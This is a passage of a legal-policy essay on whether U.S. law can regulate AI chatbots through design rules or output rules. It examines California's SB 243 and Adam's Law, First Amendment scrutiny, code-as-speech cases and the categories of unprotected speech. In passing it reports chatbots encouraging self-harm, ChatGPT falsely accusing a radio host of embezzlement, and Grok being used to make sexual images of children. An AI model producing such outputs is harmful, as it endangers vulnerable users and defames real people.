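# Regulating AI by System Design or by Output: Free-Speech Law, Evasion and Effectiveness

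## The two kinds of rule and the free-speech tests they face

Governments can make two broad kinds of rule about artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Design rules govern how a company builds a system, sets it up and offers it to the public, while output rules govern what the system produces. A law that makes companies switch off a chatbot's memory for children is a design rule, and a law that forbids a chatbot to encourage suicide is an output rule, though both may aim at the same harm.

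The difference matters legally in the United States because these systems produce text, pictures and sound, and the First Amendment bars federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech. Whether a chatbot's replies count as anyone's speech is disputed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) argued that AI currently has no free-speech rights of its own, but that the people who read its output or talk to it do, so the ordinary rules mostly apply.

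Design rules appeal partly because a judge may see them as product regulation. They also fit the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's theory that software architecture governs behavior much as law does. It is uncertain whether courts will treat design rules as product regulation, and most of the relevant decisions so far concern social media. Those decisions apply only partly to AI, because a social network mainly arranges what its users post, while a chatbot composes its own replies.

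### Where law can act on an AI system

People make a series of choices before a chatbot's reply reaches a user, and a legislature can attach a duty to any of them or to the finished output. The developer first collects training data, the text from which the model learns. Training turns that text into model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The company running the service then writes system instructions, a text that the model receives before every conversation. It may add filters, separate programs that screen users' messages or the model's replies and block some of them. User accounts hold what the company knows about the user, perhaps an age and a link to a parent. The interface is what the user sees, such as the chat window, reminders and notifications. Logs record what went into the model and what came out.

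Suppose a state wants to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm. It could make developers remove suicide instructions from the training data, or forbid the release of weights that fail a safety test. It could require specific wording in the system instructions, a filter, limits on children's accounts, a crisis-line button in the interface or the keeping of logs. It could instead penalize the company when a chatbot's reply encourages self-harm.

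First Amendment protection varies with the stage of an AI system being regulated. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of licensing schemes for dangerous models, concluded that the amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that it likely protects text people use a model to create. They consider hardware unprotected and software a gray area. They note that one of their main cases, a 1990s dispute over encryption code, is not binding precedent. System instructions are also hard to classify because they look like configuration but are written sentences, so a law dictating them comes close to dictating speech.

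### Design, output and hybrid rules

A design rule is one whose breach an inspector could find without reading, viewing or hearing anything the system has produced. An output rule is one whose breach depends on the content of the system's text, images, audio or video. Legislators word a hybrid rule as a duty about design, but an inspector can establish a breach only by examining outputs. "Build the chatbot so that it does not encourage self-harm" is a hybrid rule, since an inspector cannot determine from the settings or code whether the company has complied.

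Here are six rules that a legislature might write against self-harm conversations.

| Rule | What the inspector examines | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot must not encourage a user to self-harm | The replies | Output |
| The operator must maintain a protocol that prevents self-harm content and refers users in distress to a crisis line | The protocol, then conversations, to see whether it works | Hybrid |
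| No session may run longer than one hour | The clock, on a test account | Design |
| Memory of past conversations is off by default for minors | The settings of a new minor's account | Design |
| The operator must keep all conversation logs for three years | Whether the records exist and go back far enough | Design |
| The operator must check every user's age | The sign-up process | Design |

Small changes in wording can change a rule's category. If the law required only that the operator write a crisis protocol and post it online, it would be a design rule, because an inspector would only need to check for the document. A duty to keep conversations becomes an output rule if it covers only those that suggest a risk of self-harm, because someone has to read the conversations to know which ones the operator should have kept.

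California enacted a version of all six in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, contains two plain design rules on time. By default, a child may spend no more than one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day with an operator's chatbots, and only a parent can change those settings. Memory is also off by default, but for users 16 and over the legislature added a condition about "effective guardrails" against the erosion of safety measures, and nobody can tell from the settings page whether a guardrail is effective. The record-keeping duty is selective and applies only once an operator has warned a parent, has offered a child a direct line to crisis help, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The operator must then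 preserve for at least three years any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it.

Adam's Law requires "reasonable measures to prevent" the chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm. That phrase turns a rule about output into a hybrid one. An operator that took sensible precautions has a defense even if the chatbot gives a banned reply, but a regulator trying to prove a breach will, in practice, still start from that reply.

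Newsom had vetoed a blunter hybrid rule a year earlier. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other behaviors. The bill was a hybrid because it was written as a restriction on which products companies may offer to children, but the only practical way to learn what a chatbot is capable of saying is to prompt it and check its output.

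### SB 243, clause by clause

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York had enacted similar disclosure and safety provisions earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). SB 243 contains all three kinds of rule and is short enough to examine in full.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many interactions. This definition depends on what the system can do, whatever its maker sells it for. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the same definition, which the newer statute borrows, to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The bill excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service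 and similar tasks. It also excludes video-game bots that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and voice assistants that sustain no relationship and generate no outputs likely to stir the user's emotions. For games and voice assistants, then, the content of a system's output helps determine whether the law applies.

Section 22602(a) requires a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. This is an output rule because it sets no requirements for how the product is built, and the duty arises only from how the conversation comes across. The rule is mild because it bans no words and an operator can comply by showing the notice to everyone.

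Section 22602(b) forbids an operator to let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicidal or self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral to a hotline or text line when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm. The more natural reading seems to make this clause a hybrid rule, because a protocol that never prevents such content is hardly one "for preventing" it. On a narrower reading, an operator breaks the clause only by having no protocol, which an inspector can check by asking for the document. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website, which is a design rule because an inspector can check compliance by reading the website, without examining any chatbot output.

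Section 22602(c) gives operators three duties toward users they know are minors. The first is to tell them that they are dealing with AI. The second is to remind them, by default at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Both are design rules that an inspector can check with a test account. The third, another hybrid rule, is to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct.

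Sections 22603 and 22604 are both design rules. From July 1, 2027, section 22603 requires operators to report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals in the previous year, which software can count. They must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but this duty concerns what users type, so nobody has to read the chatbot's replies. Section 22604 requires a general notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

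Enforcement comes partly from users. Under section 22605, anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The evidence they need depends on the kind of rule. A session record would show a missing break reminder, but proving that the crisis protocol failed would require the transcript.

Adam's Law replaces the clause on minors with a much longer list of duties. Eichen and Leong explain that the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties don't start until July 1. The text doesn't delay the deletion of the old clause, so for the first half of 2027 California seems to have neither the old duties toward minors nor most of the new ones, and children will have to rely on the clauses that protect users of every age.

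### Does the rule burden speech?

When a company sues to block one of these clauses, or defends itself against one, the court first asks whether the clause burdens speech at all. According to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026), a survey of the case law by the research arm of Congress, a law can burden speech directly, by restricting or compelling expression, or incidentally, by regulating ordinary conduct. The speech may belong to the company or to its users.

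The challenger bears the burden here and can lose by failing to meet it. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block a state law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalized feed mirrors the user's own interests and is not free speech (Stanciuc 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A federal trial court in Arkansas reasoned similarly about infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts as the user moves down the page. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court found that users would still have easy access to the same amount of speech if the law replaced infinite scroll with a "load more" button. The same court thought that "like" and comment features did involve expression.

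A chatbot session cap is harder to justify on that reasoning because it ends the conversation, whereas a "load more" button leaves the reader free to continue. The free-speech group FIRE made roughly this objection to state chatbot bills in *Same old playbook, new target*, arguing that time limits, lockouts and blanket age checks burden both the developer who designed the chatbot and the user who chooses what to say to it.

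How free-speech law applies to memory defaults is unsettled. Some courts think limits on collecting personal data don't burden speech, but the Supreme Court has held that restricting how people use information they already possess can implicate their right to speak. A rule against storing a child's conversations might therefore survive a challenge more easily than a rule against drawing on them later. Adam's Law defines persistent memory by the later use.

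If a rule burdens no speech, the free-speech inquiry largely ends, and the state needs only a rational reason for the law, which it almost always has. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a federal limit on obtaining drivers' records, which an appeals court upheld under that standard.

### Content-based or content-neutral?

If the rule does burden speech, the judge next decides whether it is content-based. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about a town's rules for outdoor signs, a law is content-based if it applies to speech "because of the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed". This is mostly a question of law, so neither side has to prove the answer with evidence.

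A ban on replies that encourage self-harm is content-based because it singles out a topic and a message about it. Courts have readily reached the same conclusion about similar rules for social media. Texas required platforms to filter out content that promotes or glorifies self-harm, along with several other categories, and a trial court called the requirement "as content based as it gets". The appeals court kept the filtering rule blocked, but for a different reason, which was that federal law overrode it. A rule that caps every session at one hour, whatever the parties discuss, looks content-neutral.

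An output rule can be content-neutral, and a design rule can be content-based. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), another case about signs, the city treated advertisements for things on the same premises differently from advertisements for things elsewhere. An official had to read a sign to know whether it advertised something on the premises. The Supreme Court still held the rule content-neutral, because the city looked at the words only to draw a neutral line based on location. So a rule is not necessarily content-based just because an official must read the speech to apply it. Sunstein suggests a ban on deepfakes as an AI example. He thinks courts should treat it as neutral because it depends on how someone made the image, not on the substance of its message.

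A design rule can also be content-based. A rule that developers must remove text about suicide from their training data is a design rule, because an inspector could check the data without seeing a single reply. But it selects by topic, so it is about as content-based as a filter. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated a California default that hid "like" counts from minors as content-based, although anyone can check such a setting without reading a post.

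Exemptions can also expose a law to challenge. Virginia capped minors' use of social media at one hour a day unless a parent changed the limit, but exempted services consisting mainly of news, sports, entertainment and some other material. A trial court held that the exemptions favored certain subjects and made the law content-based. A session cap for chatbots could face the same objection if it had similar exemptions. A challenger could also raise it against California's SB 243, which excludes a video-game bot only if it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. California could respond that its exclusions only mark off chatbots that do not act as companions. It could cite the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and has held that a law defining platforms by their features refers to "a form of expression, not a subject matter". It is unclear which side would win.

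### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

The classification determines how much the government has to prove. Courts presume a content-based law unconstitutional and normally apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests" and that no less restrictive means would do. A few kinds of speech, such as fraud, defamation and obscenity, are exceptions because the First Amendment has historically left them unprotected. Sunstein argues that they are equally unprotected when they come from AI, but much talk about suicide falls outside these categories.

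Strict scrutiny is hard to satisfy, as litigation in Arkansas shows. The state made platforms liable for knowingly exposing minors to content that promotes self-harm or suicide, if the minor then died by suicide or was badly hurt in the attempt. According to the Congressional Research Service, the trial court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in preventing self-harm, but blocked the law because Arkansas had not shown why its existing criminal ban on encouraging suicide was insufficient. Arkansas also banned designs that a platform knows or should know cause users to attempt suicide, develop an eating disorder, buy drugs or become addicted to the platform, which amounts to a hybrid rule. Its lawyers argued that liability depended on results and not on content. The court rejected that argument for the first three results and applied strict scrutiny, because a platform could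 avoid them only by changing what people see.

A law can survive strict scrutiny. One judge on the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, concluded that the state's parental-consent law for social media did.

A content-neutral law that burdens speech faces intermediate scrutiny. The test usually comes from *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), which concerned a federal requirement that cable companies carry local television stations. Under *Turner*, the government must show an important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. The law need not be the least restrictive option, but it may not "burden substantially more speech than is necessary". *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) applies a similar test and also requires that the law leave open ample alternative channels for communication. In *Ward*, the Supreme Court upheld a New York City rule that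 required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound system and technician, to keep the volume down. That rule is a clear example of a design rule for speech. The government bears the burden of proof under both cases.

Neutral rules can fail this test. Sunstein imagines a law that allows people to use AI only between 9:00 and 9:15 in the evening, or only in gas stations. Neither restriction mentions a topic, but he expects that courts would strike down both. A trial court found that Mississippi's law requiring parental consent for minors' social media accounts failed intermediate scrutiny because it blocked minors from everything on the sites, whether or not the material could harm them. Judges disagreed when they applied the same test to Florida's restrictions on accounts for children under 16. The trial court called the restrictions "an extraordinarily blunt instrument",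 but two of three appeals judges thought the law was likely valid and let it take effect for the time being, partly because it did not restrict older teenagers and kept children only from holding accounts on platforms with addictive features.

The one-hour cap in Adam's Law would probably get this treatment. It helps the law's case that parents can lift the cap. But an operator that does not determine users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, and may not change the default settings until it actually knows that a user is not a child. An adult on such a service could therefore have a conversation cut off after an hour. California would have to show that the cap does not burden substantially more speech than protecting children requires.

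Rules that require a company to speak, such as SB 243's requirements to give notices and publish a protocol, face separate tests for compelled speech. Rules that require a company to get permission before release raise the problem of prior restraint.

### Vagueness

A law can also fail because it is unclear what it forbids. Courts worry about this more when speech is at stake, because a company that is unsure what is forbidden will suppress lawful speech to be safe. Officials can also use a vague standard against views they dislike. The challenger has to show that the law is too vague.

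The leading example is California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on children's data and online safety. It barred services from using a child's personal information in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Ninth Circuit held the provision likely void because it gave no guidance on what counts as detrimental and would require a company to assess the effect on any single child who used the service. Adam's Law defines psychological harm by its effect on "a reasonable child", possibly in response to that ruling.

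A one-hour cap is very clear, and so is a default that is either on or off. Output and hybrid rules run a greater risk of vagueness. Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", and two careful engineers could easily disagree about when a chatbot's praise meets that description. But vagueness depends more on loose wording than on the kind of rule. An early version of SB 243, summarized in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) as it stood that July, would have required reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally. FIRE complained that the bill left developers guessing about undefined "rewarding" features. The enacted law contains neither phrase.

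Precise legal categories do not always cure vagueness. Sunstein considers a statute barring generative AI from producing any speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected. He thinks it might be unconstitutionally vague, even though by definition it would reach no protected speech, because the doctrine on unprotected speech is too complex to serve as the basis for criminal liability.

### Facial and as-applied challenges

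The last question is how broadly the challenger attacks the law. In an as-applied challenge, a company argues that the state cannot enforce the law against particular speech. In a facial challenge, it asks the court to strike down the whole law, usually before anyone has enforced it. Technology trade groups have favored facial challenges.

Outside free-speech law, someone challenging a law on its face usually has to show that it is invalid in every application. Under the First Amendment's overbreadth test, the challenger need only show that a "substantial number" of the law's applications are unconstitutional, judged against its plainly legitimate ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made clear that this still requires examining everything the law covers. Trade groups had challenged Florida and Texas laws on how platforms moderate content. The Court accepted that platforms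 make protected choices when they curate a feed, but it sent both cases back because nobody had worked out what else the laws covered. For example, a rule that interferes with expression in Facebook's News Feed might not do so in its direct messages.

One odd consequence, according to Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026), is that the Florida case went on toward trial in June 2026 even though the judge thought nobody could comply with the law. Ohio's parental-consent law survived partly for the same reason. One of the two Sixth Circuit judges who upheld it ruled that the challengers had not supplied a record from which a court could sort the law's valid applications from its invalid ones, and never decided whether the law passed any level of scrutiny.

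*Moody* makes a statute like SB 243 somewhat harder to challenge on its face. The law probably covers dedicated companion apps and some general-purpose assistants, and its duties range from timed break reminders to a protocol for blocking content. A trade group bringing a facial challenge would have to show how each duty affects each kind of product, and would find that several duties burden speech very little. The legislature also made the provisions severable, so a court could strike down the self-harm protocol and leave the break reminders and annual reports in place. A company sued by an injured user under section 22605 can argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to the conversation at issue, without having to address other chatbots.

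## The case for regulating design

Supporters of design rules start from the idea that software regulates people whether or not a legislature acts. In *Lex Informatica*, an early version of the argument, the law professor Joel Reidenberg (1997) wrote that "technological capabilities and system design choices impose rules on participants", and that policymakers should recognize and encourage those rules. Katyal (2022) says this theory provided the backbone of Lawrence Lessig's better-known book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*.

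In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, a short essay from 2000, Lessig used the internet's basic protocols as his main example. They move data between networks regardless of what the data contains or who sent it. That makes censorship difficult, so Lessig thought the protocols protected free speech somewhat as the First Amendment does. But engineers could add identity checks and content ratings on top, which would remove that protection. Small design choices would then matter a great deal. For example, one kind of age check confirms only that a visitor is an adult, while another also reveals the visitor's name, address and citizenship.

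Lessig concluded: "Our choice is not between 'regulation' and 'no regulation.' The code regulates." Programmers will make the rules in any case, and the choice is whether the public gets a say in them. On this view, a company that turns on a chatbot's memory for every child has already made a rule for children, and a legislature that requires it to be off replaces that rule with its own.

However, the essay offers only qualified support for design rules. Lessig called code a threat to liberty and wanted constitutional values to limit both legislatures and companies. If a design choice can restrict speech as effectively as a statute, so can a statute that dictates the design choice. Critics such as Daphne Keller have raised objections of this kind.

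Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, extended the argument to product design, first in a 2018 book about privacy and later for AI. Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a Senate subcommittee that "there is nothing value-neutral about any information technology", because every design makes some things easier and others harder. Facial recognition, for example, makes people easier to watch. Hartzog therefore rejected the common advice to regulate only the uses of a technology. He also put little faith in user choice, since people can click only on the options that a company gives them. He urged Congress to draw on the law of defective products and to ban the most dangerous designs outright, which would go further than a one-hour session limit that a parent can lift.

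### Four claims for design rules

The most important argument in court for regulating design is that it doesn't require the government to judge ideas. An inspector can check a session limit without considering whether the conversation was about homework or suicide. For this reason, Thayer (2026), in *Ai Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions on chatbots and instead require accounts, age verification, parental controls and disclosures. The argument holds for rules that regulate only design, but not for hybrid rules.

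Supporters also argue that design rules apply before anyone gets hurt. Thayer compares chatbots to swimming pools. Under the doctrine of attractive nuisance, an owner whose pool may tempt children has to fence it before an accident happens. Hartzog goes further and would consider licensing, which would require a company to justify its system before selling it. Output rules also prevent some harm, since a company that fears a penalty will test its product. But the penalty comes after a child has read the reply, and in a suicide case no remedy can undo the harm.

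A third advantage is that outsiders can check compliance from a test account, without knowing how the model works or sampling enough conversations to catch a rare bad reply. But Hartzog's testimony describes audits, assessments and similar procedures as "half-measures" that companies have turned into box-checking. The easiest rule to inspect may do little good. For example, a test account can confirm that a break reminder appears every three hours, even if every child dismisses it.

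### Is function different from expression?

The last claim is that a law regulating what software does is not a regulation of speech. Federal courts have tested this claim on several kinds of program, and the government has mostly won, though not always for the reason the claim's supporters give.

*CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers marketed it as a system to follow mechanically. They had not registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, as federal law required of commodity trading advisors. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the First Amendment did not protect the program as sold. Although the signals were words, customers were supposed to obey them without using any judgment.

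A year later, the same court, the Second Circuit, decided *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program called DeCSS that removed the encryption from DVDs. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids distributing tools for breaking such protection. Film studios sued, and the trial judge ordered Corley to stop posting the program or linking to sites that carried it.

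The appeals court held that the First Amendment never protects code a programmer uses to instruct a computer. Code addressed to an ordinary user may be protected, depending on whether it engages the user's mind. Code that one programmer shares with another can convey information, so the court treated DeCSS as covered. Because the law applied to DeCSS only for its capacity to make a computer decrypt a disc, the court used intermediate scrutiny, and it upheld the law. *Corley* therefore gives design rules less support than their supporters sometimes suggest, since the government still had to pass a First Amendment test, though the program's function made that test easier.

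*Green v. Department of Justice* involved the same copyright statute. Matthew Green, a computer security researcher, wanted to publish work on breaking digital locks, and the inventor Andrew Huang wanted to sell a device for editing protected video, along with its code. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to block the law. It accepted that code can be speech, but found the law content-neutral because officials would look at the code only to learn what it does. The reasoning resembles that of *City of Austin*, the case about on-premises signs. The court rejected the plaintiffs' remaining facial challenge in 2024.

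Later cases involved firearms rather than films. In *Rigby v. Jennings* (2022), gun owners challenged a Delaware law that banned distributing computer files that could program a 3D printer to make a gun. A federal trial judge blocked, on Second Amendment grounds, some of the law's limits on possessing and making untraceable guns. But she declined to block the ban on distributing files, because it was aimed at what the files could make a printer do.

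### The Third Circuit's test for code

The challenge to a similar New Jersey law produced the most detailed recent ruling on code. The 2018 law made it a crime to give anyone in the state, except registered or licensed manufacturers, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun parts. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for printing a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number, and files about rifle parts. It argued that all of its code was protected speech.

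In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that a court cannot assume it does. Anyone who claims protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Judges should consider the code's technical nature and purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code communicates.

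An earlier appeals court had compared source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a musical score, which expresses something even though few people understand it. Krause rejected the comparison because a score has no purely functional use. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she noted that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it.

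The company lost because its complaint did not make clear which files the law covered, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add those facts, but it refused. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether files for printing guns are protected. Everytown Law, from a gun-control group that had supported New Jersey in the case, overstated the result in the title of *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had also improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for code that judges find expressive.

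The panel firmly rejected the company's vagueness challenge, which helps supporters of capability rules. The company argued that "may be used" was hopelessly unclear, because a file that is useless to one programmer might be enough for another. Krause replied that the law covers a narrow class of files and that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact. The question may be hard in some cases, but juries can answer it.

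The ruling may not last, because Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". According to the Supreme Court docket in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the state waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. As of early December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

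### TikTok and the data justification

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a different kind of structural rule. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or have it shut out of American app stores and hosting services. TikTok argued that this burdened its expression, including its content moderation. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and held that the government's interest in keeping Americans' personal data from a foreign adversary justified the law. Congress had also worried about secret manipulation of what users see, which is closer to a concern about content, but the Court found that Congress would have passed the law over the data concern alone.

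Thayer reads the case to mean that a platform law does not necessarily invite First Amendment review if its main justification is unrelated to content. That reading seems too generous, since the court did review the law before upholding it. The court also relied heavily on national security, a justification unavailable to a state that regulates a chatbot for teenagers.

The case still suggests how a legislature might defend a rule that limits a chatbot's memory. It could present the rule as a limit on the personal information companies gather about children, and build a legislative record about privacy. But most legislators who want such limits also worry about what a chatbot says to a lonely child it remembers, so they would need to show that they would have passed the rule for privacy reasons alone.

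### Code that acts and models that talk

With the partial exception of *Vartuli*, the software cases all concern code that does something other than produce words. DeCSS unlocks a disc, and a gun file directs a printer. A language model's function is to produce words, so a legislature that restricts that function restricts the production of text that people read. This makes function much harder to distinguish from expression.

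Krause's opinion uses two helpful examples, aeronautical charts and a guide to wild mushrooms. Courts have treated the charts as products, comparable to a compass, because pilots rely on them as technical tools. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit contrasted such charts with the mushroom guide, which it considered "pure thought and expression". It held that the publisher was not liable, even though two readers who trusted the guide had eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A chatbot that answers a question about mushrooms looks more like the guide. An AI agent that moves money or runs commands on a server looks more like DeCSS, at least while it is giving instructions to other machines.

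Supporters of design rules can reasonably reply that DeCSS also led to expression, since people used it to watch films, but was still restricted because the copyright law applied whatever the film was about. A rule requiring a chatbot to switch off memory or end a session after an hour similarly applies whatever the chatbot says. The argument is much weaker for a rule against systems capable of encouraging self-harm, because nobody can describe that capability without describing a message. Minnesota, which relies on the software cases to defend its ban on nudification tools, has to argue that making a certain kind of picture is a function in the sense used in those cases.

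### Are model weights speech?

A legislature could also regulate the model itself. Mark and Scher argue that training algorithms are protected and weights are not, because people read the algorithms but not the weights. Engineers write training algorithms in programming languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. The weights instruct a machine, so Mark and Scher liken them to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*, the 1990s encryption case.

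*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than they suggest. As Krause points out, the court expressed no opinion on whether object code could be expressive, because the record contained nothing about its expressive uses. *Corley*, however, treated object code as covered by the First Amendment when one programmer shares it with another.

Mark and Scher also compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans for elevator shafts and foundations carry information between engineers but remain functional. They acknowledge that a skyscraper doesn't speak, while a model's functional parts may be inseparable from its expressive ones. They answer that building a model is not itself expressive. That may be right about the developer, but it doesn't address the users, who lose access to the model's text if the state blocks the release of the weights.

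Their confidence about algorithms also needs qualifying. A law against publishing a training algorithm would burden communication between people, while a law against running it on a large cluster of chips would mainly burden an instruction to a computer, which is never protected under *Corley*. Under the Third Circuit's test, protection for weights would likewise depend on how they are used. Researchers who release weights so that others can study how a model works could describe an exchange of ideas in their complaint, as Defense Distributed failed to do. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access to the model would find it much harder to claim that the weights communicate anything.

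## The case for judging outputs

Supporters of output rules would leave all these engineering choices to the company and apply the law only when a system produces something harmful. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, the law professor Daniel Lyons (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects much of what chatbots write, but that states can still punish the kinds of speech the amendment has never covered.

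The simplest argument for judging outputs is that it targets the harm itself. A one-hour session cap interrupts a conversation about algebra just as it does one about suicide, and it allows encouragement to self-harm until the hour is up. A rule against encouraging self-harm avoids both mistakes. Judging outputs also leaves lawful uses alone. The software that makes a fake nude of a classmate may also retouch wedding photographs, and a law against publishing the fake doesn't restrict the retouching.

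Companies may also find cheaper safeguards than a legislature would. To prevent a forbidden reply, a company can retrain its model, add a filter, limit some accounts or hire reviewers, and it can switch when a better method appears. But the cheapest way to avoid liability may be to refuse a whole topic, such as suicide, even when a teenager asks how to help a friend. Output rules spare lawful uses only if companies can tell harmful outputs from lawful ones at a reasonable cost.

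### The unprotected categories

The legal argument for output rules is that the First Amendment has settled exceptions, and a law that stays within them normally avoids strict scrutiny. Six of these exceptions matter most for AI.

| Category | What it covers | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation | Usually at least negligence; for public figures, knowledge that the statement is false, or recklessness |
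| Fraud | A false statement that someone relies on and loses by | Knowledge that it is false, and intent to mislead |
| True threats | A serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence | At least recklessness about how others will take it |
| Incitement | Words likely to produce imminent lawless action | Intent to produce it |
| Obscenity | Patently offensive sexual material that appeals to prurient interest and lacks serious value | Knowledge of the material's character |
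| Child sexual abuse material | Sexual images of real children | Knowledge of what the images show |

A legislature can't easily add to this list. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to create a new exception for videos of animal cruelty. A legislature also can't punish only the unprotected speech it dislikes. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Court explained that a government may ban libel but may not ban only libel that criticizes the government.

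The categories also leave out much of what worries legislators about AI. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Yiyang Mei, 2026) concludes that none of the exceptions for obscenity, hate speech and fighting words fits sexual deepfakes or political misinformation well. Lyons expects courts to strike down laws against chatbot messages that promote self-harm or anorexia. He would treat the *Garcia* lawsuit over a teenager's suicide the same way, since the alleged harm came from the chatbot's words.

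### Whose state of mind?

Even when an output fits a category, someone must be legally responsible for it. In a defamation case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about the plaintiff to someone else, that the statement caused harm (which the law sometimes presumes), and that the defendant was at fault. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

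When a newspaper is sued for libel, lawyers ask what the reporter and editor knew before they printed the statement. At a chatbot company, usually no employee sees a statement before the user does. The law doesn't attribute knowledge to the model, and the user may not know that the answer is false. Everyone at the company may know that chatbots sometimes invent facts, but that is different from knowing that a particular statement is false.

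*Walters v. OpenAI* shows the difficulty of holding a company liable for its model's false statements. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 because ChatGPT had warned about errors, the journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone reckless. A plaintiff would have a better case if the model repeated a false statement after the plaintiff had told the company about it.

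Incitement is harder still to prove. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state must show that the speaker directed the words at producing imminent lawless action and that they were likely to produce it. A chatbot's reply might well persuade an angry user to attack someone that night, but the company almost certainly didn't want the attack and may have trained the model to discourage violence. The standard for true threats is lower, because the Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that recklessness is enough. A company would be easier to sue under that standard if it released a model after its own tests had shown the model threatening people.

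Suing or prosecuting users makes more sense when they deliberately ask for the harmful output. Police have arrested several people for using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to produce sexual images of children. In July 2026, Techdirt reported that xAI was suing a user over such images while other people were suing xAI over Grok's outputs.

### Wholly synthetic images of children

The exception for child sexual abuse material has a gap that image generators have made more important. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of children even when they are not obscene, mainly because making them involves abusing a child. In 1996, Congress also banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaged in sexual conduct, including images made entirely by computer.

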